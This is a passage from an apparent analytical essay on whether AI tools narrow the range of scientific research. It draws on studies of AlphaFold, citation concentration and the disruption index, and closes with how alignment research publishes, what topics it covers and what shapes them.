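Sun and colleagues also examined this wider research, using a language model to identify 248,191 papers that drew on structural information. By 2025, the share of these papers on genes with no experimental structure was 5.6 percentage points above its earlier trend. There was also 29% more research than expected on human genes that an earlier study had identified as neglected.

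The first of these results agrees with Hill and Stein but may partly reflect how Sun and colleagues selected the papers. Before AlphaFold, a paper on a gene with no known structure would rarely have used structural information. Afterwards, a biologist already studying that gene could add a predicted structure, which would bring the paper into the sample. The share of sampled papers on such genes would then rise even if no one changed subject. Counting all papers on each gene, whether or not they used structural information, would avoid this problem.

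### Information where there had been little

Sun and colleagues offer a simple model of when a tool directs researchers towards unfamiliar problems. A researcher chooses the project with the highest expected payoff, which is the chance of success times the value of the result, minus the cost. The tool's effect on that choice depends on how much it multiplies each project's chance of success.

Suppose a tool raises the chance of success from 80% to 90% for a familiar protein and from 10% to 40% for an obscure one. If studying either protein costs the same, the obscure one was the better choice without the tool only if a result on it would be more than 8 times as valuable as a result on the familiar one. With the tool, that threshold falls to 2.25 times. If the tool had helped only with the familiar protein, the obscure one would have become less attractive.

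Before AlphaFold, molecular replacement was a tool of the second kind, because it worked only for proteins with relatives whose structures had been solved. AlphaFold made it work for many others. Similarly, scientists who train their own models first need plenty of data on a topic, which could help explain why Hao and colleagues found more AI papers on topics whose papers mention data more often. AlphaFold's users didn't need such data, because its predictions gave them information they would otherwise have had to wait for.

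AlphaFold still needed a lot of data. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 experimental structures, and it works best when a protein has many relatives with known sequences. Mohnen and Gans found that its coverage depends strongly on the number of such relatives but hardly at all on how similar the protein is to the nearest one with a solved structure. AlphaFold could therefore predict structures for proteins that had none, but usually only when many related sequences were already known.

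The experiments researchers do now may also affect later systems. If Mohnen and Gans are right, the archive is gaining more examples of known proteins in new shapes but fewer entirely new folds. Models trained on it could then improve more on familiar proteins than on others.

### Where the extra research came from

A relative increase doesn't show that the total amount of research grew. Suppose biologists publish 100 papers on solved proteins and 100 on unsolved ones, and then shift ten papers' worth of work from solved proteins to unsolved ones. Unsolved proteins now have 110 papers and solved ones 90, a relative increase of 22%, but the total is still 200. Research would still have moved towards less-studied proteins, but by drawing work away from solved ones.

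The extra attention could also have come from outside protein science. Protein research could have become broader while drawing people and money from fields with no comparable tool. Sun and colleagues found that after AlphaFold's release, the share of gene papers using structural information grew by 0.46 percentage points per year, up from 0.10 before. They didn't examine what the researchers using this information would otherwise have studied. Hill and Stein's data cover only research on proteins, so they can't show whether work on other subjects declined. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they can't rule out that AI is concentrating science on problems that suit it.

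## What could cause the narrowing

Researchers have offered several explanations for the narrowing that some of these studies report. Scientists may prefer subjects with plenty of data, cite papers because others cite them, or rely on famous papers because there are too many new ones to read. Quick, fashionable work may also help their careers. The narrowing may also come partly from how a study selects and measures papers. Each of these could make science look narrower even if nobody used AI.

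The main studies differ in how much they can show about cause:

| Study | Tool | Period | Unit compared | Measure | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans | Online journals | 1945–2005 | Journals, subfields | Distinct articles cited, citation concentration | Same journal with fewer issues online | Narrower |
| Larivière and colleagues | None | 1900–2007 | Papers | Papers needed for 80% of citations | Earlier years | Broader since about 1990 |
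| McCabe and Snyder | Online archives | 1980–2005 | Journal volumes | Share of articles cited | Volumes not yet online | Broader for older volumes |
| Hao and colleagues | AI methods | 1980–2025 | Papers | Knowledge extent | Non-AI papers in the same discipline | Narrower |
| Castro-Torres and colleagues | AI methods | 1960–2024 | Papers, books and other works | Share in the five most common topics | Works using other methods | Narrower |
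| Kusumegi and colleagues | LLMs | 2018–2024 | Authors | Type, age and citations of references | Authors with no detected LLM use | More varied sources per author |
| Bekkerman and colleagues | LLMs | 2015–2025 | Pairs of papers | Average distance | Trend before 2022 | Little change |
| Doron-Arad and Mossel | None | 2015–2025 | Passages | Text resembling recent work | Earlier years | More alike |
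| Hill and Stein | AlphaFold | 2017–2024 | Proteins | Papers per protein | Proteins with known structures | Broader |
| Mohnen and Gans | AlphaFold | Before and after 2021 | Proteins | New experimental structures | Proteins that AlphaFold predicts less well | Narrower |

The best evidence about cause comes from the study of online archives and the two AlphaFold studies, because scientists didn't choose who got those tools or when. The results of these three studies conflict. The narrowing is most consistent in the two studies of AI methods, but both compare papers by scientists who chose to use AI with papers by scientists who didn't.

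### Data on a few promising options

The "streetlight effect" is named after the story of someone who searches for lost keys under a lamppost because the light is better there. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows how accurate data could have this effect even on rational researchers.

In their model, each person picks a project, everyone sees the results, and then each person picks again. Everyone who picks a project gets its full value, even if they copied someone else's discovery. One of their examples has five people and five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15, for an average of 3.6. If nobody has any information, the five people try different projects and then all switch to the best. They have a 67% chance of finding a project worth 15,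 and each earns about 14.6 on average over the two rounds.

Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6. A person who tries an unknown project instead earns, on average, 2.4 less in the first round and only 1.8 more in the second, from a 20% chance of earning 9 more. So everyone picks the known project twice and earns 12, and nobody finds a better one. If one person had explored, all five could have used the result in the second round, for a total average gain of 9. The group does worse because each person would rather leave the exploring to someone else.

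Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model on 180 people, most of them students, who searched in groups of five for gems hidden in five mountains. Some rounds began with the researchers revealing one mountain's gem. When that gem had medium value, the share of unknown mountains that groups explored fell by 39 percentage points. These groups were 56% less likely to find a top gem than groups with no information, and they earned about 5% less. Revealing a low-value gem made no significant difference, and revealing a top gem raised earnings.

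They then looked for the same pattern in research on the genetic causes of 5,519 diseases, using a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. For example, a 1982 study found a moderate link between the gene APOA1 and Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of HDL cholesterol. Researchers followed that lead and didn't discover until 1999 that the cause was another gene, ABCA1. Early leads for Gardner syndrome, a disease of the colon, were weak, so researchers searched more widely and found the gene responsible in 1991.

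Across the database, diseases with a medium-strength lead by 2000 were 11 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough than diseases with only weak leads, and their breakthroughs took 1.7 years longer. The paper's introduction gives larger figures of 16 points and 2.8 years, but for a set of 3,864 diseases.

Diseases with medium-strength leads could simply be harder to explain. To test for this, Hoelzemann and colleagues used the fact that scientists tend to study a gene earlier if mice have a version of it, because experiments are cheaper. For some diseases, more of these genes happen to be medium-strength leads. Using this variation, they also found that medium-strength leads were linked to less exploration and later breakthroughs.

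The test isn't fully convincing, because the same scores determine which genes count as medium and which count as breakthroughs. A disease with many medium genes may have no breakthrough gene to find. When the team kept only diseases that had a breakthrough by 2019, the delay remained, but exploration over the whole period was no lower.

The genetic data go back to 1980, so a streetlight effect can occur without AI. But these results support only part of what Hao and colleagues propose. In the model, "data" means a result that shows one project to be fairly good, whereas Hao and colleagues mean the raw material for training and running AI models. A huge archive of satellite images, for example, makes some projects easier without showing which will turn out well.

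The effect also depends on how much of the field the data cover. Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend "floodlights" that cover a whole field, and mention AlphaFold as an AI system that provides broad predictions. That fits the shift towards little-studied proteins that Hill and Stein found. But Mohnen and Gans describe a problem that remains even with broad coverage. A laboratory pays to solve the structure of an unfamiliar protein, but much of the benefit may go to whoever trains the next AI system on that structure.

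### Popularity that feeds on itself

In his reply to Gingras and colleagues, Evans argued that popular papers attract even more attention online. Part of his evidence was a music experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*.

Salganik and colleagues let 14,341 participants, most of them from a website for teenagers, listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest, randomly divided among eight "worlds", also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

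Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts. Inequality was greater in a second experiment, which listed songs in order of popularity instead of in a randomly arranged grid. Different songs also succeeded in different worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

This is strong evidence that visible popularity can cause concentration, because participants were randomly assigned to see the counts or not. It is less clear how far the finding applies to scientists, who have more reason to read a paper carefully before relying on it. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real cultural markets, where marketing and critics also affect what people choose.

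The experiment also concerns attention, and all 48 songs remained available however few people downloaded them. Popularity would narrow the topics of research only if scientists also chose their questions by what others cite. Hao and colleagues found almost no link between a topic's share of AI papers and how often its other papers were cited. After Bing gained a chatbot, its users moved towards slightly less-cited works. In a citation experiment, language models chose the same papers as one another even though the researchers had hidden the citation counts, so visible popularity can't have been the reason.

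Popularity is therefore a better explanation for the top papers' growing share of citations than for the clustering of AI papers. A search provider could test this explanation by hiding citation counts from a random half of users and comparing what the two halves read and cite.

### The growth of the literature

Scientific output grows by about 4% a year, according to a figure that Doron-Arad and Mossel cite. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that this growth can itself keep attention on established work. They propose two mechanisms:

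- Readers and reviewers with too much to read judge new papers by how they relate to famous ones. Authors respond by tying their work to those papers.
- New ideas compete for attention. If they arrive too quickly, none has time to spread through the field before others displace it.

They tested this on 90 million papers in 241 subjects, with 1.8 billion citations between them. In electrical and electronic engineering, citations shifted towards the top as the field grew:

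| Papers published per year | Share of citations to the top 0.1% | Share to the top 1% | Share to the bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | Just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | Just over 20% |

Part of this shift may come from the way citations are counted. The bottom half of papers can receive 43.7% of citations only if most papers have nearly the same number. In the smaller field, most of the papers counted probably had just one citation that year, which would keep the measured inequality low.

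The list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans compared the order of the top 50 papers in one year with their order in the next, using a correlation that equals 1 if the order stays the same. The correlation was 0.25 for fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for those with 100,000. Again, chance would produce some of this difference. A paper that averages 4 citations a year could easily get 2 or 6, which might move it many places, while one that averages 400 will usually stay between 360 and 440.

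Fields also age as they grow, and an older field may have settled on its main works. In Chu and Evans's *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, a tenfold increase in papers raises the correlation by 0.09 after controls for subject and year. Two tenfold increases, from 1,000 papers to 100,000, would therefore raise it by 0.18, a little over a third of the difference between 0.25 and 0.74.

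The supplement also follows individual authors in electrical engineering. When the field was ten times larger, a citation by the same author was about 2 percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 1%. The shift therefore didn't come only from new researchers with different habits. Chu and Evans acknowledge they can't rule out other causes.

Growth in the number of papers could narrow attention without AI, but only slowly. At 4% a year, a tenfold increase takes almost 60 years. Four years of such growth would raise the correlation by less than 0.01, so growth can't explain a sudden change in the 2020s. It could matter more in fast-growing fields such as AI. If language models help scientists write more papers, they could speed up this growth and so narrow attention, even if each user reads more widely.

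### Career incentives

Funders and universities often judge scientists by how much they publish and how often others cite them. Requarth (2026), in *AI won't fix a broken system*, argues that this leads scientists to choose safe projects that will reliably produce papers, and that AI helps them do so faster. He notes that only about 19% of applications to UKRI, the main British public research funder, succeed. In a 2015 Pew Research Center survey, seven years before ChatGPT was released, 69% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science said that projects expected to yield quick results had too much influence on the direction of research.

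Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues make a similar argument in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026). Scientists who use AI have more papers and citations, which are the easiest things for evaluators to count, but their work shows no similar gain in novelty. Hao and colleagues also found that AI papers made up a larger share of papers in the most-cited quarter of journals. Scientists may therefore have good career reasons to use AI, even though much of the measured advantage probably comes from differences between those who adopt it and those who don't.

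Research could also narrow because open datasets make formulaic papers easy to produce and the pressure to publish gives people a reason to write them. GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) describes a study that compared the number of papers based on 36 major health and biomedical datasets with a forecast from earlier trends. The group reports a surge of low-quality, formulaic manuscripts that may be systematic and AI-assisted.

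But incentives can also encourage scientists to work on different topics. In the gem experiment, information about a medium-value gem no longer reduced exploration when only the first person to choose a mountain could earn anything from it. In the genetic data, medium leads lowered the chance of a breakthrough by 17 percentage points in the diseases with the fewest researchers, but had no significant effect in those with the most. Rewarding scientists for being first, rather than for the number of papers they publish, may encourage them to explore.

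Direct evidence for incentives is weaker than the evidence for data or popularity, because none of these studies changed how scientists were rewarded and then measured which topics they chose. Hao and colleagues also found almost no relation between a topic's share of AI papers and its priority for AI funding. A better test would compare the topics of scientists who won long-term funding with those of applicants who narrowly missed it.

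### Selection and measurement

Some of the apparent narrowing comes from which scientists and papers are compared, rather than from a change in what scientists study. AI users already differed from other scientists early in their careers, and papers chosen for their similar abstracts tend to lie close together in embedding space. A group of papers can also be narrow without making science as a whole narrower.

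Papers may also look more alike because authors organise them in the same way. Bekkerman and colleagues found that the share of computer science papers with the same five standard sections in the same order rose from 25% to 55% between 2015 and 2025. The trend began before language models and didn't change noticeably after 2022. This shared structure would raise some measures of similarity even if the papers' subjects stayed as varied as before.

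Format is less likely to explain the increase in closely matching passages. Doron-Arad and Mossel removed licensing and funding statements and used only passages from 15% to 78% of the way through each paper, which leaves out most introductions and conclusions.

The choice of measure can reverse the result. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI score higher on two measures of novelty, including one based on new combinations of existing knowledge. A geology paper that uses a neural network could score well on that measure because it combines distant fields, even if hundreds of other papers apply the same network to the same kind of rock. AI papers can each be more novel and still cover fewer topics as a group.

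### The claimed decline in disruptive papers

People often cite a 2023 study by Park, Leahey and Funk as further evidence that science is narrowing. It reported that papers and patents had become much less "disruptive" since the mid-twentieth century. Their measure, the CD index, is

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where *F* is the number of later papers that cite a work but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both, and *R* is the number that cite only its references. If these are 6, 2 and 2, the index is 0.4. But if the database has lost the work's reference list, the eight papers that cite it all count towards *F*, the other two drop out, and the index is 1, the highest possible score.

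*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) reports about 970,000 papers with a disruptiveness score of 1 in a reconstruction of the original data. In a similar open database, 97% of papers with that score had no recorded references. The team checked 100 of those and found that 93 did contain references. Papers recorded without references have become less common over time, and excluding them almost eliminates the decline in papers' disruptiveness.

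*Nature* published a version of this critique in August 2026, with a reply. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park works, the original team applied the critics' statistical model and still found a large decline. The team also objected that a fifth of the works in the critics' dataset were items such as obituaries and book reviews, not research.

Another criticism of the disruption index is that it falls as reference lists get longer, even when no references are missing from the data. With longer lists, a later paper that cites a work is more likely to cite one of that work's references too. The Economist reports that Petersen and colleagues reanalysed the data to account for this and concluded that disruption may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) rejects using the index for this purpose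 altogether.

The size of any decline in disruption is therefore still in dispute. Even a real decline wouldn't show that scientists study fewer topics, because the first paper on a beetle species may build entirely on earlier methods and so count as not disruptive. The dispute also affects Chu and Evans's finding of fewer disruptive papers in larger fields and Hao and colleagues' finding of lower disruption among AI papers. It doesn't affect their results on citations and topics, which don't use the disruption index.

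### Which causes fit which pattern

The most likely explanations depend on what has narrowed:

| Pattern | Most likely causes | Less likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers cover fewer topics than other papers | Selection and measurement, then data availability | Incentives, then popularity and growth |
| The top papers receive a growing share of citations | Popularity and growth | Data availability |
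| More passages resemble recent work since 2021 | Unclear, though LLMs may have added to it | Growth |

For AI papers, selection and measurement are the first explanations to consider, because they would make these papers look narrower even if AI changed nobody's choice of subject. The next is data availability, which has experimental support and a correlation in the expected direction, but the difference between AI papers and others remained among topics with similar amounts of data. Popularity and growth mainly affect which papers scientists cite, so they explain less about which subjects AI users choose.

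The increase in matching passages is the hardest to explain. Growth is an unlikely cause because the comparison pool is fixed. The rise began before ChatGPT, and there is no obvious reason why incentives would have changed suddenly in 2021.

To separate the effect of AI from the effect of data, researchers could study large datasets that became public at a time scientists didn't choose. They would measure the range of all papers in each affected field, with or without AI. If that range shrank equally in fields with high and low AI use, the data alone would be the more likely cause. If it shrank more in fields with high AI use, and the two groups of fields had similar growth and funding, that would be evidence of AI adding to the narrowing. If only the AI papers clustered around the new data and the range of the whole field stayed the same, AI users would have moved towards the data without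 narrowing the field.

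## What carries over to research on AI alignment

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. The best-known results on AI and the breadth of science don't cover it. Hao and colleagues left out computer science, where most alignment papers belong. They also included only journal and conference papers, which excluded preprints and online posts. Kusumegi and colleagues removed the core AI subfields before estimating how LLMs affect output. They used submissions to a machine learning conference only in their test of prose complexity.

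Other studies include the fields closest to alignment. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that AI papers in computer science were concentrated on fewer topics than other papers, though the gap was smaller than in most fields. Bekkerman and colleagues found that computer science papers had been growing more alike since at least 2015, well before ChatGPT. Doron-Arad and Mossel found that in 2025, the share of text in machine learning papers that closely resembled recent work was 3.4 times its 2015–2020 average, or 2.8 times when they filtered out generic machine learning content.

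Alignment papers are too small a part of these samples to affect the averages much. Safety research as a whole makes up only about 2% of AI research, even under a broad definition, according to *Still a drop in the bucket* by ETO, a project that tracks trends in technology research. At that rate, one in 2,500 random pairs of AI papers would consist of two safety papers. Alignment research could therefore become much narrower or broader without visibly changing the average distance between papers.

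### How alignment researchers publish

AI alignment research developed partly outside academic publishing. For *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues collected 707 papers from arXiv and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers share and discuss their work. Most of the theory was on the forum and most of the applied work was on arXiv. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the respondents called the forum their main platform for sharing research.

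Citation databases mostly miss forum posts. OpenAlex also drops references to documents outside its index, so a paper that cites ten forum posts and two journal articles would appear to cite only the two articles. A study of alignment based on these records would mainly describe the part of the field that publishes like the rest of computer science.

The field is also small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, and that the number was growing by about 21% a year. The estimates come from organisations' staff pages, LinkedIn and published work. One commenter noticed that the author kept revising the figures for past years upwards, and suggested that the true number could be 1.5 to 2 times as high.

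Counting the field's papers is harder because AI safety has no authoritative journal, no single category in the main archives and no widely accepted definition, as ETO's *How we define AI safety* explains. ETO counted about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found only 2,182 safety papers among the 69,290 main-track papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. They mainly studied how safety research treats harm to Black communities, but they also sorted the papers by topic.

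Much of the difference comes from what each count includes. Silva and Oduro counted only research on risks from highly capable AI, such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control. Their classifier classified as safety research only 27% of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had included under a broader definition. One example is safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error without doing damage along the way. It is a major theme in the literature review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), but Silva and Oduro labelled similar work as general machine learning.

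### The topics of safety papers

Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify papers by title and abstract. Their counts for some of the topics were:

| Topic | What researchers do | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Study how a model works internally | 761 | 35% |
| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find harmful behaviour | 422 | 19% |
| Alignment training | Train a model to behave as intended | 398 | 18% |
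| Adversarial robustness | Make a model resist misleading inputs | 127 | 6% |
| Scalable oversight | Help people supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check | 113 | 5% |
| Agent foundations | Develop theories of goal-directed agents | 37 | 2% |
| Scheming and deception | Study whether models hide their aims | 14 | 0.6% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether a model could, for example, help build weapons | 11 | 0.5% |
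| Control | Limit the damage a misaligned model could do | 2 | 0.1% |

The first three topics account for 72% of the papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a count of papers at three machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, also puts interpretability first, followed by alignment training, adversarial robustness and red-teaming.

Interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while research on attacking, defending, constraining and testing models rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, and Silva and Oduro write that it "almost disappeared". But the number of agent foundations papers at these conferences hardly changed, from six in 2020 to seven or eight in 2025, while the total number of safety papers they found grew from 34 to 1,282.

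Whether this counts as narrowing depends on the measure. Silva and Oduro divided the topics into seven groups. In 2020, one group had more than half of the papers, and by 2025 none did, so the field had become more balanced by that measure. But newcomers had also become unlikely to come across a conference paper on theory.

These counts leave out a lot of alignment research. Silva and Oduro excluded preprints, workshops, company reports and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. They found only two papers mainly about control, although *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists ten full-time researchers at Redwood Research, an organisation that specialises in it. If theorists still publish mostly on the forum, as they did in 2022, counting only conference papers will make theory look rarer than it is.

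Arb Research covers more of this work in its annual review of technical AI safety. For the 2025 edition, the reviewers searched papers, forum posts and social media, and sorted about 800 links into roughly 70 research agendas. The 2024 edition had about 300 links, but the reviewers attribute the increase partly to looking harder. According to the review's *Methodology* page, evaluations had grown large enough to need their own top-level section. The reviewers also say they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone can already write a paper about, so even a search designed to include early conceptual work finds little of it.

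### Benchmarks and open models as data

In the natural sciences, AI papers were more common on topics where papers often mention data. In alignment, the closest equivalents to such data are probably benchmarks, which are standard tests that a computer can score, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. In Silva and Oduro's sample, 94% of safety papers used automated metrics and 38% analysed model internals, while about 1% studied people. Analysing a model's internals requires its weights, so researchers outside the company that built it usually have to work on open-weight models.

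This pattern fits the data explanation, but it isn't evidence that AI tools changed anyone's choice of topic, because machine learning researchers relied on benchmarks long before LLMs. Even among the ethics papers at the same ten conferences, 69% used automated metrics.

AI tools could still strengthen the preference for measurable questions, because AI agents can work for days on a problem if a computer can score each attempt. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a system of this kind:

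1. Four AI agents write a shared survey of earlier methods for fixing a particular alignment failure.
2. Five other agents work on the failure in parallel. Each one reads the survey and a leaderboard of results so far, searches the web, ranks a few possible methods and writes a short paper on its first choice.
3. Once a monitor has approved the code, the agent trains a model with the method under a fixed budget.
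4. A separate evaluator tests the model on data that the agents can't see and posts the result for all of them.
5. Each agent repeats the process for up to 48 hours, or until its results stop improving.

The system needs a known failure and a benchmark that measures it. It couldn't determine whether that failure is the most important one to fix, because no benchmark scores answers to that question.

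*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks. This gap could influence which projects researchers choose, by the same logic as in Sun and colleagues' model of AlphaFold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI raises the chance of success from 50% to 80% for a benchmark project and from 10% to 12% for a conceptual one, and that the two cost the same. Without AI, the conceptual project is the better choice if its result would be more than 5 times as valuable. With AI, that threshold rises to almost 7 times. A study of researchers' actual choices would be needed to show whether the effect exists.

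Not all theoretical work is open-ended, though. A computer can check a formal proof, so AI might speed up the mathematical parts of agent foundations as much as it speeds up work on benchmarks. It would be much harder to check whether the definitions in the proof describe the systems people are worried about.

Leaving more research to AI could also reduce the variety of ideas. If models tend to reuse existing ideas, alignment researchers who let them choose projects may get many variations on published methods. If the models also judge the results and rate their own output more highly, those variations may score better than a person's original idea.

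This is speculation, and any effect would depend on which tasks researchers delegate to AI. A researcher who uses AI only for coding might have more time to think about what to study.

### Popularity in a small field

Popularity might have a stronger effect in a community of several hundred people than in a large science. Many alignment researchers read the same forum, which displays each post's points. In the music experiment by Salganik and colleagues, visible download counts made downloads more unequal. No one seems to have run a similar experiment with alignment posts, so it isn't clear whether points affect what researchers study.

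People in a small field also have less need to rely on popularity when choosing what to read. Covering every safety paper from the ten conferences in 2025 would have meant reading three or four a day, which is too many to study closely but few enough to skim their abstracts. Chu and Evans found that in fields with about 1,000 papers a year, the list of most-cited papers still changes a lot from year to year.

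Alignment may not stay that small. The number of safety papers at the ten conferences roughly doubled each year between 2020 and 2025, and three more years at that rate would bring it above 10,000. Based on Chu and Evans's estimates, tenfold growth alone would probably make the list of top papers only slightly more stable.

Popularity matters more if readers have no other guide to quality. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot study that coded alignment papers for good research practice, such as stating limitations openly. The papers did well on limitations, but none had independent verification. Some overlap would be useful in a field like this, because teams that study the same question can check one another's results. Hao and colleagues also accept that overlapping work can help replication. But Andersen argued that a narrow focus helps most when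 researchers share a working theory, and alignment researchers don't have one.

AI agents might follow one another too. In the automated system described above, all five agents read the same survey and see one another's scores on a leaderboard. This could draw them towards the same methods or help them avoid repeating work. Researchers could test this by running the agents with and without the leaderboard and comparing the variety of methods they try.

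### The shortage of non-users

The methods of the earlier studies would be hard to apply to alignment research. Almost every alignment paper is about AI, so a classifier like the one Hao and colleagues used would put nearly all of them in the same group.

Detecting LLM-assisted prose might not work much better. Bekkerman and colleagues found that words associated with LLMs changed most in computer science, whose researchers adopted the tools early. Alignment researchers study these models, so they probably use them at least as much as computer scientists do. People who map the field also use them. Silva and Oduro used Claude to find related work and edit their text, and Arb Research used LLMs to filter its links.

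If 95 of every 100 alignment researchers use AI, the other five are unlikely to be typical. They might work on pure theory or object to using the systems they study. Their topics would then differ from those of AI users even if the tools had no effect.

Published counts of alignment papers sort them by topic, venue or institution, not by whether their authors used AI. There may be no published bibliometric study of AI use within alignment research. Instead of looking for non-users, a study could compare researchers who got access to AI tools at different times. For example, if a company gave a new research agent to some of its alignment teams several months before the others, the teams still waiting could serve as the comparison group.

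### Laboratories and funders

A few organisations can also change what the field studies, for reasons unrelated to tools. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, six organisations account for about a third of the technical researchers. The largest are the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50, and the AI company Anthropic, with 40. The field looks much less concentrated when defined broadly. ETO's *AI safety* page ranks Carnegie Mellon University first for 2019–2024, with 646 articles out of tens of thousands.

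Companies have their own reasons for choosing topics, such as making their products reliable. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from leading companies (255 papers) and universities (438) between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies' papers focused on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and few covered policy or risks that appear after release.

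A single organisation can greatly affect the size of a research area. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical research as having closed in 2024, and the institute as an advocacy organisation from then on. The institute had accounted for 10 of the 18 researchers under agent foundations. A study comparing 2023 with 2025 would find that research on agent foundations shrank by more than half while AI use was rising, even if AI tools had nothing to do with the decline.

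Funders can have a similar influence. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for Arb Research's review and also funds some of the research in it. The review's *Methodology* page lists the organisation's request for proposals among its maps of safety research. If a large funder asks for work on certain topics, researchers at many institutions may move towards them at the same time, which would look similar to the effect of a shared tool. To separate the effects of funding and employment from those of AI, a study would have to compare researchers who have the same employer or funder but different access to AI. In a field of about 600 people, those groups would be very small.
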